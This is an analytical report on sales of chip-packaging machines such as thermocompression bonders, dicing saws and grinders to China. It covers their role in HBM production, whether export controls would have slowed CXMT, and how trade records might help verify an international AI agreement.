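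It is hard to tell what dicing saws and grinders are used for, because HBM requires both but so do many other products. Factories cut up almost every wafer they make and thin many of them. The saw in the American customs ruling was imported for Samsung Medison, which makes medical ultrasound equipment. A grinder's specifications help a little. SK hynix thinned the chips for its 12-layer HBM3 to 30 micrometres, according to Patel, so a grinder that can't grind that thin is unlikely to be for the newest HBM. But one that can is also useful for stacked flash memory, and customs data don't record how thin a machine can grind. The buyer's identity is therefore better evidence of how these machines are used.

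A TC bonder narrows the possible uses much more, though it doesn't prove that the buyer makes HBM. Intel owned nearly 300 of them in January 2022 and expected a new plant in Malaysia to double that number. It used them for processors, including many that a standard flip-chip bonder could have handled. Huawei and the contractor ASE had also tried the machines for phone chips. *HANMI*, a product page from the distributor DKSH, attributes demand for Hanmi's TC bonders to both HBM and DDR5, the current generation of ordinary computer memory.

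Knowing the exact model and its options can resolve some of this ambiguity. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, a specification sheet for a TC bonder, says the machine can stack chips or place them side by side. The machine handles chips down to 50 micrometres thick, and thinner ones on request. A company that wanted to stack 30-micrometre memory chips would have to ask for that option.

Hanmi sells some TC bonders designed specifically for HBM, and these give the clearest indication of use. The new ones it showed in Shanghai in March 2026 instead join processors and HBM on an interposer, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026). A Chinese order for either kind would be good evidence of an AI-related use. An order for "TC bonders" with no model named would be stronger evidence if it came from CXMT, which makes only memory,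 than if it came from a contractor such as Tongfu, which might use them for laptop processors.

### The House committee's customer data

The best evidence about individual customers comes from a study of companies that mainly supply front-end equipment rather than packaging equipment. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that examines competition with China, published its findings on the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment. These are Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together they have an estimated 80–85% of the world market. They gave the committee sales data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025.

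The five companies earned $38 billion from plants in China in fiscal 2024, including revenue from services. This was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. Some of them told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, which freed them to ship a backlog of Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022. The increase may therefore overstate how fast Chinese demand was growing.

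State-owned companies provided 69% of the 2024 revenue. The committee counted a company as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately held at least 50.1% of it. Samsung, SK hynix and all other foreign owners, together with China's private companies, therefore accounted for no more than 31%. The figures cover only these five suppliers, and the share could be quite different for bonders.

However, state ownership is a poor guide to AI use. According to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), state investment funds hold "well over 30%" of CXMT. If they hold less than half, CXMT may not count as state-owned under the committee's definition, even though it is China's main hope for HBM, while a state-owned maker of car chips would count.

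The committee also found that 45% of four toolmakers' combined China revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from companies that were restricted as of February 2025. It left out Applied Materials, whose figures used an older list of restricted companies and omitted their affiliates.

The 45% figure includes sales made before the United States restricted the buyer. In 2024 Lam and KLA earned 20% of their worldwide revenue from companies on the February 2025 list, but only 2% from companies that were already restricted when they bought. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, the same two shares were 19% and 9%. ASML sold $2.98 billion to companies already restricted, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and the three American companies sold $786 million. These sales total about $5 billion, or 13% of the $38 billion.

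The study also defines "restricted" broadly, to include companies on any of three American lists and their known affiliates. Only the Entity List directly limits exports, while the other two limit investment or identify companies with military ties. CXMT was not on the Entity List, but it counts as restricted because the Defense Department lists it as a Chinese military company.

Some of the sales to restricted companies were licensed, so they were lawful and do not count as uncontrolled. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 and denied 22. Another toolmaker applied for 66 over a similar period and received 39.

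The committee did not look for illegal sales or allege that any toolmaker had broken the law. It relied on the companies' own data, which it assumed were accurate.

SMIC, the flash memory maker YMTC and three companies linked to Huawei were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. CXMT was a customer of four, and its affiliate Changxin Jidian, which the committee did not count as restricted, was a customer of all five. CXMT and its affiliate bought foreign equipment for making wafers, but the customer data don't show which companies sold them bonders or grinders.

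The committee concluded that controls should cover the whole of China, because Chinese companies work together to get around rules about particular buyers. It suggests that Lam may have replaced restricted customers with newer companies doing the same work. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's revenue from customers already under restriction fell by $900 million, while its revenue from companies on the February 2025 list rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. This pattern fits the committee's explanation, but sales data only show who bought a machine, so they can't establish whether a tool at SMIC is making AI processors or chips for cars.

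A similar request to Hanmi, ASMPT, Besi and Disco would probably test the third premise better than any further work on customs codes. Even a list of each company's 30 largest Chinese customers, with revenue by type of machine, would distinguish sales to CXMT and its packagers from sales to foreign-owned plants and makers of ordinary chips.

### Korean exports and Korean-owned plants

A commonly repeated estimate is that about half of Korean equipment exports to China go to Chinese memory makers and the rest to Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's plant in Wuxi. The estimate comes from one unnamed expert, whom Nikkei Asia quoted in May 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025).

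The estimate covers all Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China, not just packaging machines. Nikkei Asia put these exports at $1.4 billion in 2024, up 42.4% from 2023. Korean companies also sell China a good deal of front-end equipment, and TrendForce's *Top South Korean Chip Tool Makers Park Systems and Jusung Engineering* (2025) reports that two makers of this equipment did particularly well there in early 2025.

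It is also unclear which goods the $1.4 billion includes. The growth rate implies exports of just under $1.0 billion in 2023, but Silverado's chart shows $2.7 billion for that year in both Korean and Chinese customs data. Nikkei Asia presumably counted a much narrower set of goods, in which case the expert's "half" applies to only part of the trade.

The split also leaves out some obvious buyers, including SK hynix's own packaging plant in Chongqing, which TrendForce lists separately from Wuxi, and contractors such as JCET. The Xi'an and Wuxi plants both make wafers. They are large enough to need a lot of equipment, since Wuxi produces about 35–40% of SK hynix's DRAM and Xi'an about 30–40% of Samsung's flash memory, according to AMRO (2026), an economic research organisation for East and Southeast Asia. But a Korean die bonder for SK hynix would more likely go to Chongqing, so it would be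 a mistake to apply the 50% figure to Hanmi's sales.

Chinese-owned companies probably took a growing share of Korean equipment exports to China, though the figure of half is less credible. In August 2022 Korean equipment bound for China usually went to Samsung's and SK hynix's factories, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea's exports of semiconductor equipment to China fell 51.89%* (2022). Those factories remained important. Communications Today reports that SK hynix was later converting its Wuxi factory to a newer generation of DRAM, and that such upgrades probably contributed to a rise in Korean exports. By mid-2025, however, CXMT and YMTC were placing urgent bulk orders with Korean suppliers, according to DIGITIMES's *Korean equipment firms see Chinese memory makers flooding premium orders*.

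### Packaging machines at CXMT and the contractors

Several reports say that Chinese memory makers bought TC bonders. Industry sources told the Korean outlet New Daily that Hanmi had supplied the machines to Chinese clients in 2024, according to TrendForce. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) cites an April 2025 report by another Korean outlet, Money Today, that orders were rising as China expanded production of HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. A May 2025 rumour that Hanmi would stop selling to China also implied that it had Chinese clients. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) adds that China's leading DRAM maker, presumably CXMT, had begun mass production of HBM2 in late 2024.

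The reports are consistent with one another and with the timing of CXMT's HBM work. But they rely on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones, and none gives the buyer, model and number of machines for any sale. They make it likely that some TC bonders reached Chinese HBM producers, though they don't show even roughly how many.

CXMT's prospectus for a Shanghai share listing does not mention HBM, according to Wang and colleagues, and ordinary memory provided about 99% of the company's revenue in 2025. They estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of that year, less than 2%. They expect this to rise to about 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

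These estimates weaken the third premise as it applies to general-purpose machines. Any dicing saw that CXMT or its packagers bought in 2025 most likely cut ordinary memory. They could later use the same saw for HBM without any new sale, so its use in 2025 doesn't show what they will use it for in 2028.

CXMT's packaging partners make its machines harder to trace. Wang and colleagues name Tongfu, one of China's largest contractors, and two smaller companies, Peyton and Xinfeng, whose plants are next to CXMT's in Hefei. Xinfeng gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT, so a bonder sold to Xinfeng is in practice a bonder for CXMT's memory. A supplier's customer list, however, would show Xinfeng as an independent contractor. Outsiders disagree on whether CXMT bonds HBM using Samsung's method or SK hynix's, and knowing which bonders it had bought would probably make that easier to settle.

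The best direct evidence on the larger contractors is Besi's customer list, which shows that JCET, Tongfu and Huatian bought Besi equipment, but not whether they bought advanced bonders or moulding machines for ordinary chips. They may well be buying more equipment for AI now. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) describes a broad group of Chinese contractors increasingly aiming at AI and high-performance computing. *China 2.5D packaging demand surges, supporting Korean backend equipment growth* (Chiang) reports strong Chinese demand for tools that place chips side by side on an interposer. Much of this growth came after the 2025 sales estimated above.

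An ordinary-looking order from a contractor could also matter for AI chips even if CXMT's HBM failed completely, because the contractor's machines can package foreign HBM. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese companies still obtain foreign HBM, partly through intermediaries that ship it inside partly assembled modules. Someone in China then removes the memory and repackages it with a domestic processor.

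The third premise is probably true of some TC bonders sold to China in 2024 and 2025. It is true of an unknown and probably small share of grinders and dicing saws, and there is little reason to believe it of wire bonders.

### From bonders to HBM stacks

A single TC bonder can make a lot of HBM. The number of good stacks that it produces in a month is roughly:

good stacks = chips placed per hour × hours in the month × uptime × yield ÷ chips per stack

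Patel estimated that an advanced TC bonder processes 500 to 1,000 chips an hour. Besi advertises up to 1,000 chips an hour and uptime above 95% for its machine with two bonding heads. Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 stacks survive the back-end steps.

A machine that places 500 chips an hour and runs for 95% of a 720-hour month places 342,000 chips, enough for 42,750 eight-layer stacks. About 30,000 of those stacks would be good. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

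| Assumption | Good stacks per machine per month |
|---|---|
| Starting case: 500 chips an hour, 95% uptime, 70% yield, eight layers | 30,000 |
| 300 chips an hour | 18,000 |
| 1,000 chips an hour | 60,000 |
| 3,500 chips an hour | 209,000 |
| 60% uptime | 19,000 |
| 50% yield | 21,000 |
| 92% yield | 39,000 |
| 12 layers, with the same success rate per layer | 17,000 |

Throughput makes the most difference, and it depends heavily on the process. The low figure of 300 comes from *A High Throughput Two-Stage Die-to-Wafer Thermal Compression Bonding Scheme for Heterogeneous Integration* by Sahoo, Ren and Iyer (2023), who exceeded that rate with direct copper joints and thought 1,100 was possible. HBM makers use a different method, so 300 is only a cautious case here.

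The high figure applies when the bonder only tacks each chip in place and another machine completes the joints of the whole stack. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2018) reports that this could raise a machine's rate from 1,700 to 3,500 chips an hour for a four-layer stack. Both figures are well above Patel's range, so they may describe a different kind of machine. By contrast, Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal* lists low throughput as a disadvantage of bonding with a film between the chips. Until someone establishes which process CXMT uses, the same number of bonders could imply very different levels of output.

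The uptime figure is probably too high. A machine can be available 95% of the time and still stand idle because the factory has no good chips to stack or is changing products. The 60% in the table only illustrates the effect this idle time might have. The 92% yield is the earlier figure for eight bonds that each succeed 99% of the time. The 12-layer case assumes that bonding causes all of the losses in the starting case, so the added layers reduce the yield from 70% to 59%.

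If an AI processor uses eight memory stacks, one machine in the starting case could make enough stacks for about 45,000 processors a year. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, though other estimates were much higher. Five machines could have stacked enough memory for that many processors if the factory had enough good memory chips.

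The supply of chips seriously limits CXMT. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 35% of its HBM chips are good after the wafer stage. If each wafer holds 500 chips, a round figure for chips a little over a centimetre on each side, CXMT's 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 would yield about 875,000 good chips a month, which three bonders could stack. The 30,000 wafers a month expected at the end of 2026 would need about 16 bonders, and the 100,000 expected in 2028 would need just over 50. If more of its chips were good, CXMT would need more bonders to stack them.

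At about $2 million each, fifty machines would cost a little over $100 million. CXMT could spread the purchases over several years, so the bonders for all its planned HBM output might never stand out in annual trade figures.

SK hynix's purchases suggest that these machine counts are too low. It was using about 50 TC bonders for HBM4 in December 2025 and was likely to order roughly 100 more, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). At 500 chips an hour and 95% uptime, 150 machines could assemble more than 4 million 12-layer stacks a month before losses. Unless SK hynix planned to make that many, its bonders are slower in practice or are idle much of the time. CXMT has less experience with HBM and would probably produce less with each machine, so it might need two or three times the calculated number.

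## Whether controls would have made a difference

Sales of controlled chipmaking machines to China have recently fallen while sales of uncontrolled ones have risen, which looks like a sign that controls on packaging machines would have worked. In June 2026 Nikkei compared the China sales of five Japanese suppliers in the year to March 2026. The three front-end suppliers, Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric, together sold nearly 20% less than the year before, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Sales grew by roughly 20% at Advantest, which makes testers, and by nearly 10% at Disco. Japan imposed controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, most of them front-end machines, according to 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026).

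The growth figures TrendForce gives for Advantest (20%) and Disco ("nearly 10%") are almost certainly for sales to China rather than worldwide sales, though its summary is unclear on this. 齐 (2026) reports them as China figures in *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, and the companies' own results agree. Advantest's worldwide sales rose 44.7%, according to its *FY2025 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026), so 20% cannot be the worldwide figure. Disco's worldwide sales rose 11.1%, which is more than "nearly 10%", while the China sales in its securities report rose 7.7%.

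### What the comparison can show

This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in sales of the uncontrolled machines from the change in sales of the controlled ones. With Disco as the uncontrolled company, the front-end suppliers did about 28 percentage points worse; with Advantest, they did about 40 points worse. Either number measures the effect of controls only if both groups' sales would have changed by the same percentage without them.

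Nikkei's figures don't allow a before-and-after comparison, because both of its years came after Japan's controls began. Tokyo Electron also did well in China at first under the controls. Fortune (2023) reported in December that the company was seeing Chinese interest in older machines, which it could still sell. China's share of its sales reached 50% in the second quarter of 2024, then fell to 27% by early 2026. If the controls caused that fall, they did so only after a period of strong sales to China.

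Company-wide sales are also a poor measure of sales of controlled and uncontrolled machines. Much of what Tokyo Electron sells in China is presumably older equipment that the controls allow.

Adding more suppliers makes the pattern less clear. The table gives changes in each company's reporting currency. The figures for the two Korean front-end suppliers, Jusung and PSK, come from 快科技's *长鑫存储不再买单！韩系半导体设备商在华营收暴跌超40%* (2026).

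| Supplier | Main products | Period | Change in China sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai | Front-end machines | Year to March 2026 | about −20% |
| Jusung | Deposition machines | 2025 | −42% |
| PSK | Machines that strip photoresist | 2025 | −46% |
| Advantest | Testers | Year to March 2026 | about +20% |
| ASMPT | Bonders and circuit-board machines | 2025 | +12% |
| Disco | Saws and grinders | Year to March 2026 | +8% |
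| Besi | Bonders | 2025 | +1% |

PSK is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the controls reduced Japanese sales. Its machines remove photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. South Korea had no controls like the American ones, so most of PSK's Chinese customers could probably buy without a licence. Yet its China sales fell more than twice as fast as those of the Japanese front-end suppliers. With PSK as the uncontrolled company, the same arithmetic would imply that controls *raised* Japanese sales by 26 points. Jusung is a less clean test, because the American rule of December 2024 may have covered some of its deposition machines.

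American suppliers face the strictest rules, but their China sales recently grew. Based on figures from 芯智讯, Lam's China revenue was about $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 60% higher than a year earlier. Applied Materials' China revenue rose about 20% in the quarter to late April, and KLA's rose about 3%. Single quarters may not reflect a trend, but this growth makes it hard to attribute Tokyo Electron's decline to controls alone.

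### Why the two groups might have diverged anyway

One possible reason is the worldwide boom in AI chips. Advantest attributes its growth mainly to testers for AI processors and high-performance memory. Its sales for April to September 2026 rose another 60.5%, according to Advantest's *Consolidated Financial Results of FY2026 Q2 (Semi-Annual)* (2026). Disco also reports high demand from AI and high-bandwidth memory. A company whose worldwide sales are rising this fast would probably sell more in China too, whatever the rules on other companies' machines.

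Sales grew more slowly in China than elsewhere at both Disco and Advantest. Disco's sales rose 7.7% in China and 12.7% outside it, and Advantest's China growth was less than half its overall growth. China's share of sales stayed at about 41% at ASMPT and rose by little more than a percentage point at Besi. These figures don't look like a Chinese rush for packaging machines in 2025, although Besi's orders suggest that demand picked up late in the year.

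Earlier bulk buying explains more of the front-end decline. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from late 2024, argued that Chinese chipmakers had brought purchases forward because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still absorbing earlier purchases. Quartr's *Kokusai Electric (6525) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) likewise cites a return to normal in Kokusai's sales of DRAM equipment to China. Chinese buyers presumably had less reason to stockpile saws and testers, so those sales would drop less once stockpiling ended.

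Fear of controls caused much of the bulk buying, so the controls are still relevant. But because factories bought early, the fall in sales doesn't necessarily mean they ended up with fewer machines. A factory that buys ten machines in 2024, instead of five in 2024 and five in 2025, still ends up with ten.

A third explanation is that Chinese toolmakers replaced foreign ones. China's total spending on chipmaking equipment was flat in 2025, according to the Japanese equipment makers' association (SEAJ, 2026), so domestic suppliers could have gained the sales that foreign ones lost. The research firm MIR, which both Chinese articles cite, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of front-end equipment purchases in China rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. 快科技 puts the domestic share at 50% for stripping machines, which PSK sells.

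Replacement by domestic suppliers explains the front-end decline better than it explains the difference between the two groups. MIR estimates that the domestic share of back-end purchases rose from 19% to 36%, a larger increase than for front-end purchases. Foreign back-end suppliers as a group therefore lost more market share than foreign front-end suppliers, yet Disco and Advantest grew.

The type of machine probably explains this. CSET found that Chinese companies had 69% of worldwide sales of testers for simple chips in 2024, but only 5% of sales of testers for systems-on-a-chip (complex processors), the type of tester that drove Advantest's growth. MIR's back-end category includes testing, so much of its 36% may come from simple testers rather than bonders or saws.

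MIR's 36% is also far above Yole's figure of less than 14%. Using MIR's figure in the earlier rough check would lower the estimate of foreign packaging equipment sales to China from $1.6–2.2 billion to about $1.2–1.6 billion.

The front-end controls may also have increased demand for packaging machines. Analysts cited in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) say that stacking and connecting chips more densely is one of the few ways left for Chinese companies to narrow the performance gap, because controls limit their access to the tools for smaller transistors. If so, the uncontrolled group's sales no longer show what would have happened without controls, and subtracting their growth from front-end growth would exaggerate how much the controls reduced front-end sales.

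Even a clean estimate would measure suppliers' sales, but the premise is about what Chinese producers could make. Suppose the controls did reduce Tokyo Electron's China sales by 28 points. If its former customers bought Chinese machines and made just as many chips, the controls cost Japan revenue without reducing China's chip output. The Japanese comparison is therefore weak evidence for the fourth premise, and a better question is what else a refused buyer could have used.

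### What a refused buyer could have used

If South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands had all blocked sales of packaging machines to CXMT and its contractors from late 2022, CXMT would have had to rely on machines already in China or on Chinese-made ones. If only one of the four had blocked sales, CXMT could have ordered from a supplier in another country.

Even with controls, dicing saws and grinders already in China would have met much of the need. Disco's large sales of blades and wheels suggest that its Chinese customers own a lot of its equipment, and a contractor could move a saw from phone chips to HBM if it was precise enough. Cutting off blades, wheels and spare parts might have hurt Chinese companies sooner than cutting off machines. One industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers already take consumable parts from one machine to repair others.

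TC bonders for HBM would have been much harder to find, since Chinese companies had little reason to own them before they started making HBM. A buyer would have needed a Chinese-made bonder, but CSET found that Chinese toolmakers lost worldwide market share in bonding and packaging tools between 2019 and 2024. Over the same period, they gained 10 percentage points in etching and cleaning tools for advanced packaging and 3 points in deposition tools.

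CSET warns that these market shares lag behind innovation and don't measure a company's technical ability. A slump among Chinese packaging contractors, like the one Besi describes, would also lower Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market, even if their share of the Chinese market held steady.

China's largest front-end toolmakers have since moved into packaging. In September 2026, ETNews's *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (2026) described new machines from Naura (the largest of these toolmakers), AMEC (an etching specialist) and Hwatsing (a polishing specialist). The table sorts them by how far along each was.

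| Stage in 2026 | Machine | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| In development | Deposition tool for the metal under solder bumps | AMEC |
| Launched | Hybrid bonder that joins whole wafers | Naura |
| Launched | Plating tool for through-silicon vias | Naura |
| Under test at a major customer | Plasma dicing machine | AMEC |
| Starting use at a customer | Hybrid bonder that places single chips on a wafer | Naura |
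| First machine shipped | Thinning machine for advanced memory | Hwatsing |
| Supplied to HBM production lines | Polishing tools | Hwatsing |

Only the polishing tools had clearly reached HBM production, and ETNews doesn't report how many. AMEC's etchers for through-silicon vias are also an established product. Both are front-end-type machines adapted for packaging, the category where CSET found Chinese suppliers strongest. The machines that would replace Disco's or Besi's are mostly at an earlier stage. A customer can still return a machine after a first shipment, so a repeat order would be much better evidence that it works.

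None of the new machines is a TC bonder. Other Chinese companies may make one, but the three leading toolmakers seem to be skipping it to pursue hybrid bonding, which foreign HBM makers have yet to adopt. According to Hsiao, they are also trying to acquire companies to get into hybrid bonding. AMEC intends, within five years, to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment that advanced packaging needs, partly through acquisitions, which implies that it covers less than that today.

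Broader estimates of China's progress mostly concern front-end equipment. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites an estimate by the Chinese research firm JW Insights that domestic machines made up about 23% of China's equipment purchases by value in 2025, and 35% of its installed equipment. The purchase figure is close to MIR's 21% for front-end machines. It would also mean that the domestic share has risen rapidly since 2023, when CSIS put it at 9.6% and the broker Bernstein at 15%.

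The 35% is harder to interpret. The article describes it as the share of equipment already in Chinese factories, up from 25% a year earlier. If factories added a fifth to their stock of machines that year and retired none, about 85% of the new machines would have had to be Chinese to raise the share that much. The figure may instead count machines installed during the year. Chinese machines are probably cheaper on average, which would explain why their share of machines is higher than their share of spending. Under either reading, many of the Chinese machines could be cleaning and etching tools, so the figure doesn't show whether a particular bonder has a domestic substitute.

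### Would refusal have bought years?

Those who think controls would have made a difference can point to Chinese buyers' behaviour. Executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers keep buying foreign machines while they can, partly because imported tools often perform better. CSIS also found that earlier American controls set back Chinese flash memory and smartphone chip design, though it was unsure how long the damage would last.

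A worse bonder would have reduced CXMT's output without stopping production. Nobody has published a bond success rate for a Chinese TC bonder, but as an illustration, if the rate fell from 99% to 97%, the share of good eight-bond stacks would fall from 92% to 78%. At 95% it would be 66%. Each failed stack also wastes good memory chips, which CXMT is short of.

The shortage of memory chips also limits what controls could have achieved. By the earlier calculation, CXMT needed only three TC bonders to stack all of its good HBM chips at the end of 2025, or perhaps six to nine in practice. A control that let ten machines through would hardly have reduced its output that year. It might have had more effect on the larger output that CXMT plans for 2028, but by then Chinese bonders may be good enough.

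The opposing argument is that refusing to sell China equipment makes it replace foreign tools with its own sooner. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who read Nikkei's figures this way. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in discouraging controls. But industry insiders in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* also say the restrictions sped up the growth of Chinese toolmaking, so much that dozens of companies now make similar machines.

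In an example from CSIS, the flash memory maker YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its factories. The campaign occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers and included several partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so the fear of future controls was enough to prompt it. A ban on TC bonders could similarly have led Chinese contractors to stop relying on foreign saws and wire bonders that nobody had banned.

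But China was going to try to replace these machines anyway. Its 2015 industrial plan set targets for domestic chipmaking equipment, and CSIS traces the ambition back to at least 2006. Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, before the October 2022 controls. China now requires chipmakers to buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, according to TrendForce's summary of a report by the Japanese outlet Newswitch. Solar-cell equipment faced no American controls, and China came to dominate it. Continued sales of foreign bonders might have slowed the development of Chinese replacements but would not have prevented it.

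CSIS, citing Bernstein, also argues that the complexity of a technology predicts China's progress better than the strictness of controls. If that holds for packaging, refusing to export bonders to China would have delayed it less than refusing to export lithography machines, because a bonder is much simpler to copy. It is still hard to make one that places thousands of very thin chips an hour without cracking them.

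The cost to suppliers depends mostly on how broad the ban is. A ban on all packaging machines would have put at risk roughly $1 billion of annual sales at ASMPT, Besi and Disco. A ban on TC bonders for Chinese HBM producers might have cost Hanmi and its competitors a little over $100 million across several years, based on the earlier estimate of fifty machines. Lost revenue is therefore a strong objection to the broad ban but a weak one to the narrow ban, unless the narrow ban would have scared off other Chinese customers.

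The fourth premise is probably true of TC bonders for the first few years after 2022, if every foreign supplier had refused to sell them to China. CXMT would probably have made its first HBM later, or wasted more chips making it. Nobody knows whether the delay would have been six months or three years. The premise is probably false for wire bonders, saws and grinders, which Chinese companies already owned in large numbers. It becomes less true of every machine as Chinese suppliers improve, so a ban in 2027 would achieve less than the same ban would have in 2022.

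### What would settle the disagreement

Comparing via tools with bonders in HBM production could provide better evidence. The United States has controlled advanced tools for through-silicon vias since the end of 2024 but has apparently not controlled bonders. HBM producers need both, so the AI boom and CXMT's investment plans should affect demand for both in similar ways. If Chinese via tools reached volume production soon after the control while Chinese bonders lagged, that would support the argument that refusing to sell tools speeds up their replacement. If CXMT's HBM lines stood idle for lack of via tools, that would support the argument for refusing sales. The comparison would have to allow for the head start that Chinese etchers had in 2024.

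If Hanmi's rumoured halt in May 2025 happened, it could be an even more direct test. CXMT's purchase records for the following year would show whether it turned to ASMPT, bought a Chinese bonder or postponed its expansion.

The most useful evidence would be test results from a Chinese memory maker that has run a domestic TC bonder beside a Korean one on the same product. Measuring each machine's good stacks per hour every six months would show how far behind the Chinese bonder is and how quickly it is catching up.

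## Whether trade records could help monitor an AI agreement

An agreement to limit AI could require each country to declare how many AI chips it makes. A government that wanted to exceed its declared number would need somewhere to package the extra chips, so a hidden set of TC bonders could matter as much as a hidden chip plant. No such agreement exists yet, but trade records might help monitor one in three ways:

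- Checking a declaration: does a country's list of its bonders agree with what foreign suppliers shipped there?
- Spotting an unusual pattern: has trade changed in a way that justifies asking a question?
- Proving an undeclared packaging line: does a particular building hold machines that the country failed to declare?

Trade records are most useful for checking a declaration, if the buyer and seller both identify each machine. They can reveal an unusual pattern only if it is large and sudden. They can't prove that an undeclared packaging line exists, because they show that a machine crossed a border, not where it is now or how it is being used.

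### What AI-verification proposals suggest

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect violations. Customs data analysis is one of the five that need little or no access to the suspected country. They would look for unexplained surges in imports of important hardware, equipment or raw materials. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared facilities needed, they argue, that would indicate non-compliance.

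That conclusion would be too strong for chipmaking equipment, because a surge can have causes other than a secret plant. Chinese chipmakers, for example, bought machines early because they expected tighter export rules. Wasil and colleagues cite the Blue Lantern programme as a precedent, under which the US State Department examines individual arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. That is closer to inspecting named machines than to reading customs totals.

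*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) deals more directly with chipmaking equipment. It recommends monitoring the sales of companies that supply chip plants to find undeclared purchases of machines or materials. It also recommends inspecting declared plants for undeclared machines. These measures would cover packaging machines if a treaty defined "chipmaking machines" to include them.

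*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes chain-of-custody records, in which companies document each transfer and storage of components along the AI chip supply chain. It also proposes plant inspections with inventory audits, and shared export controls on AI chips and their main components. But it cautions that such controls are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

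*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates trade data analysis as "currently deployable", based on a study of customs codes 8542 (integrated circuits) and 8419 (machines that heat or cool materials). Chipmaking machines fall under a different code, 8486. Smuggled chips may pass through several intermediaries and leave a trail of repeated shipments, whereas a bonder may be shipped only once, straight from its maker to a factory. A method that works for chips could therefore fail for bonders. Ansari's examples of equipment to control (lithography machines, photomasks and silicon wafers) are also from the front end of chipmaking, not packaging.

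By contrast, Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on continuous on-site checks of how declared sites use their chips. If the treaty's technical body can't be sure that chips are idle or doing permitted work, the owner must switch them off. Trade records could support such a system by helping inspectors find undeclared sites.

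### How nuclear inspectors use trade reports

The closest precedent is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's board approved the model text in 1997. A country that adopts it must report every quarter on each export of listed nuclear equipment, including where the buyer intends to use it. The agency can then ask the importing country to confirm the details.

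Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, write that analysts use these reports to compare exporters' declarations with importers', then compare both with public trade data. If public data suggest a nuclear-related export that a country didn't report, the agency can write to ask for an explanation and, if necessary, request access to a site. Mead, in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, describes the same sequence, in which the analyst looks for outliers in quantities, dates, names and addresses, and the agency then follows up with questions or inspectors.

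The agency also uses trade data in a less adversarial way. *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Marinova, Francis and colleagues, 2018) describes using the data to assess what equipment and materials a country can obtain. For packaging, customs totals might be more useful for this kind of assessment than for finding a secret order. Several years of import data could show roughly how large a country's packaging industry is, and so how much it should be declaring.

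Goodman and Stern report that the comparisons have helped detect anomalies. Trade data have sometimes shown when an activity started or stopped, and in some cases the dates contradicted what the agency had been told. Exporters' reports also reveal purchases by countries that have not adopted the protocol.

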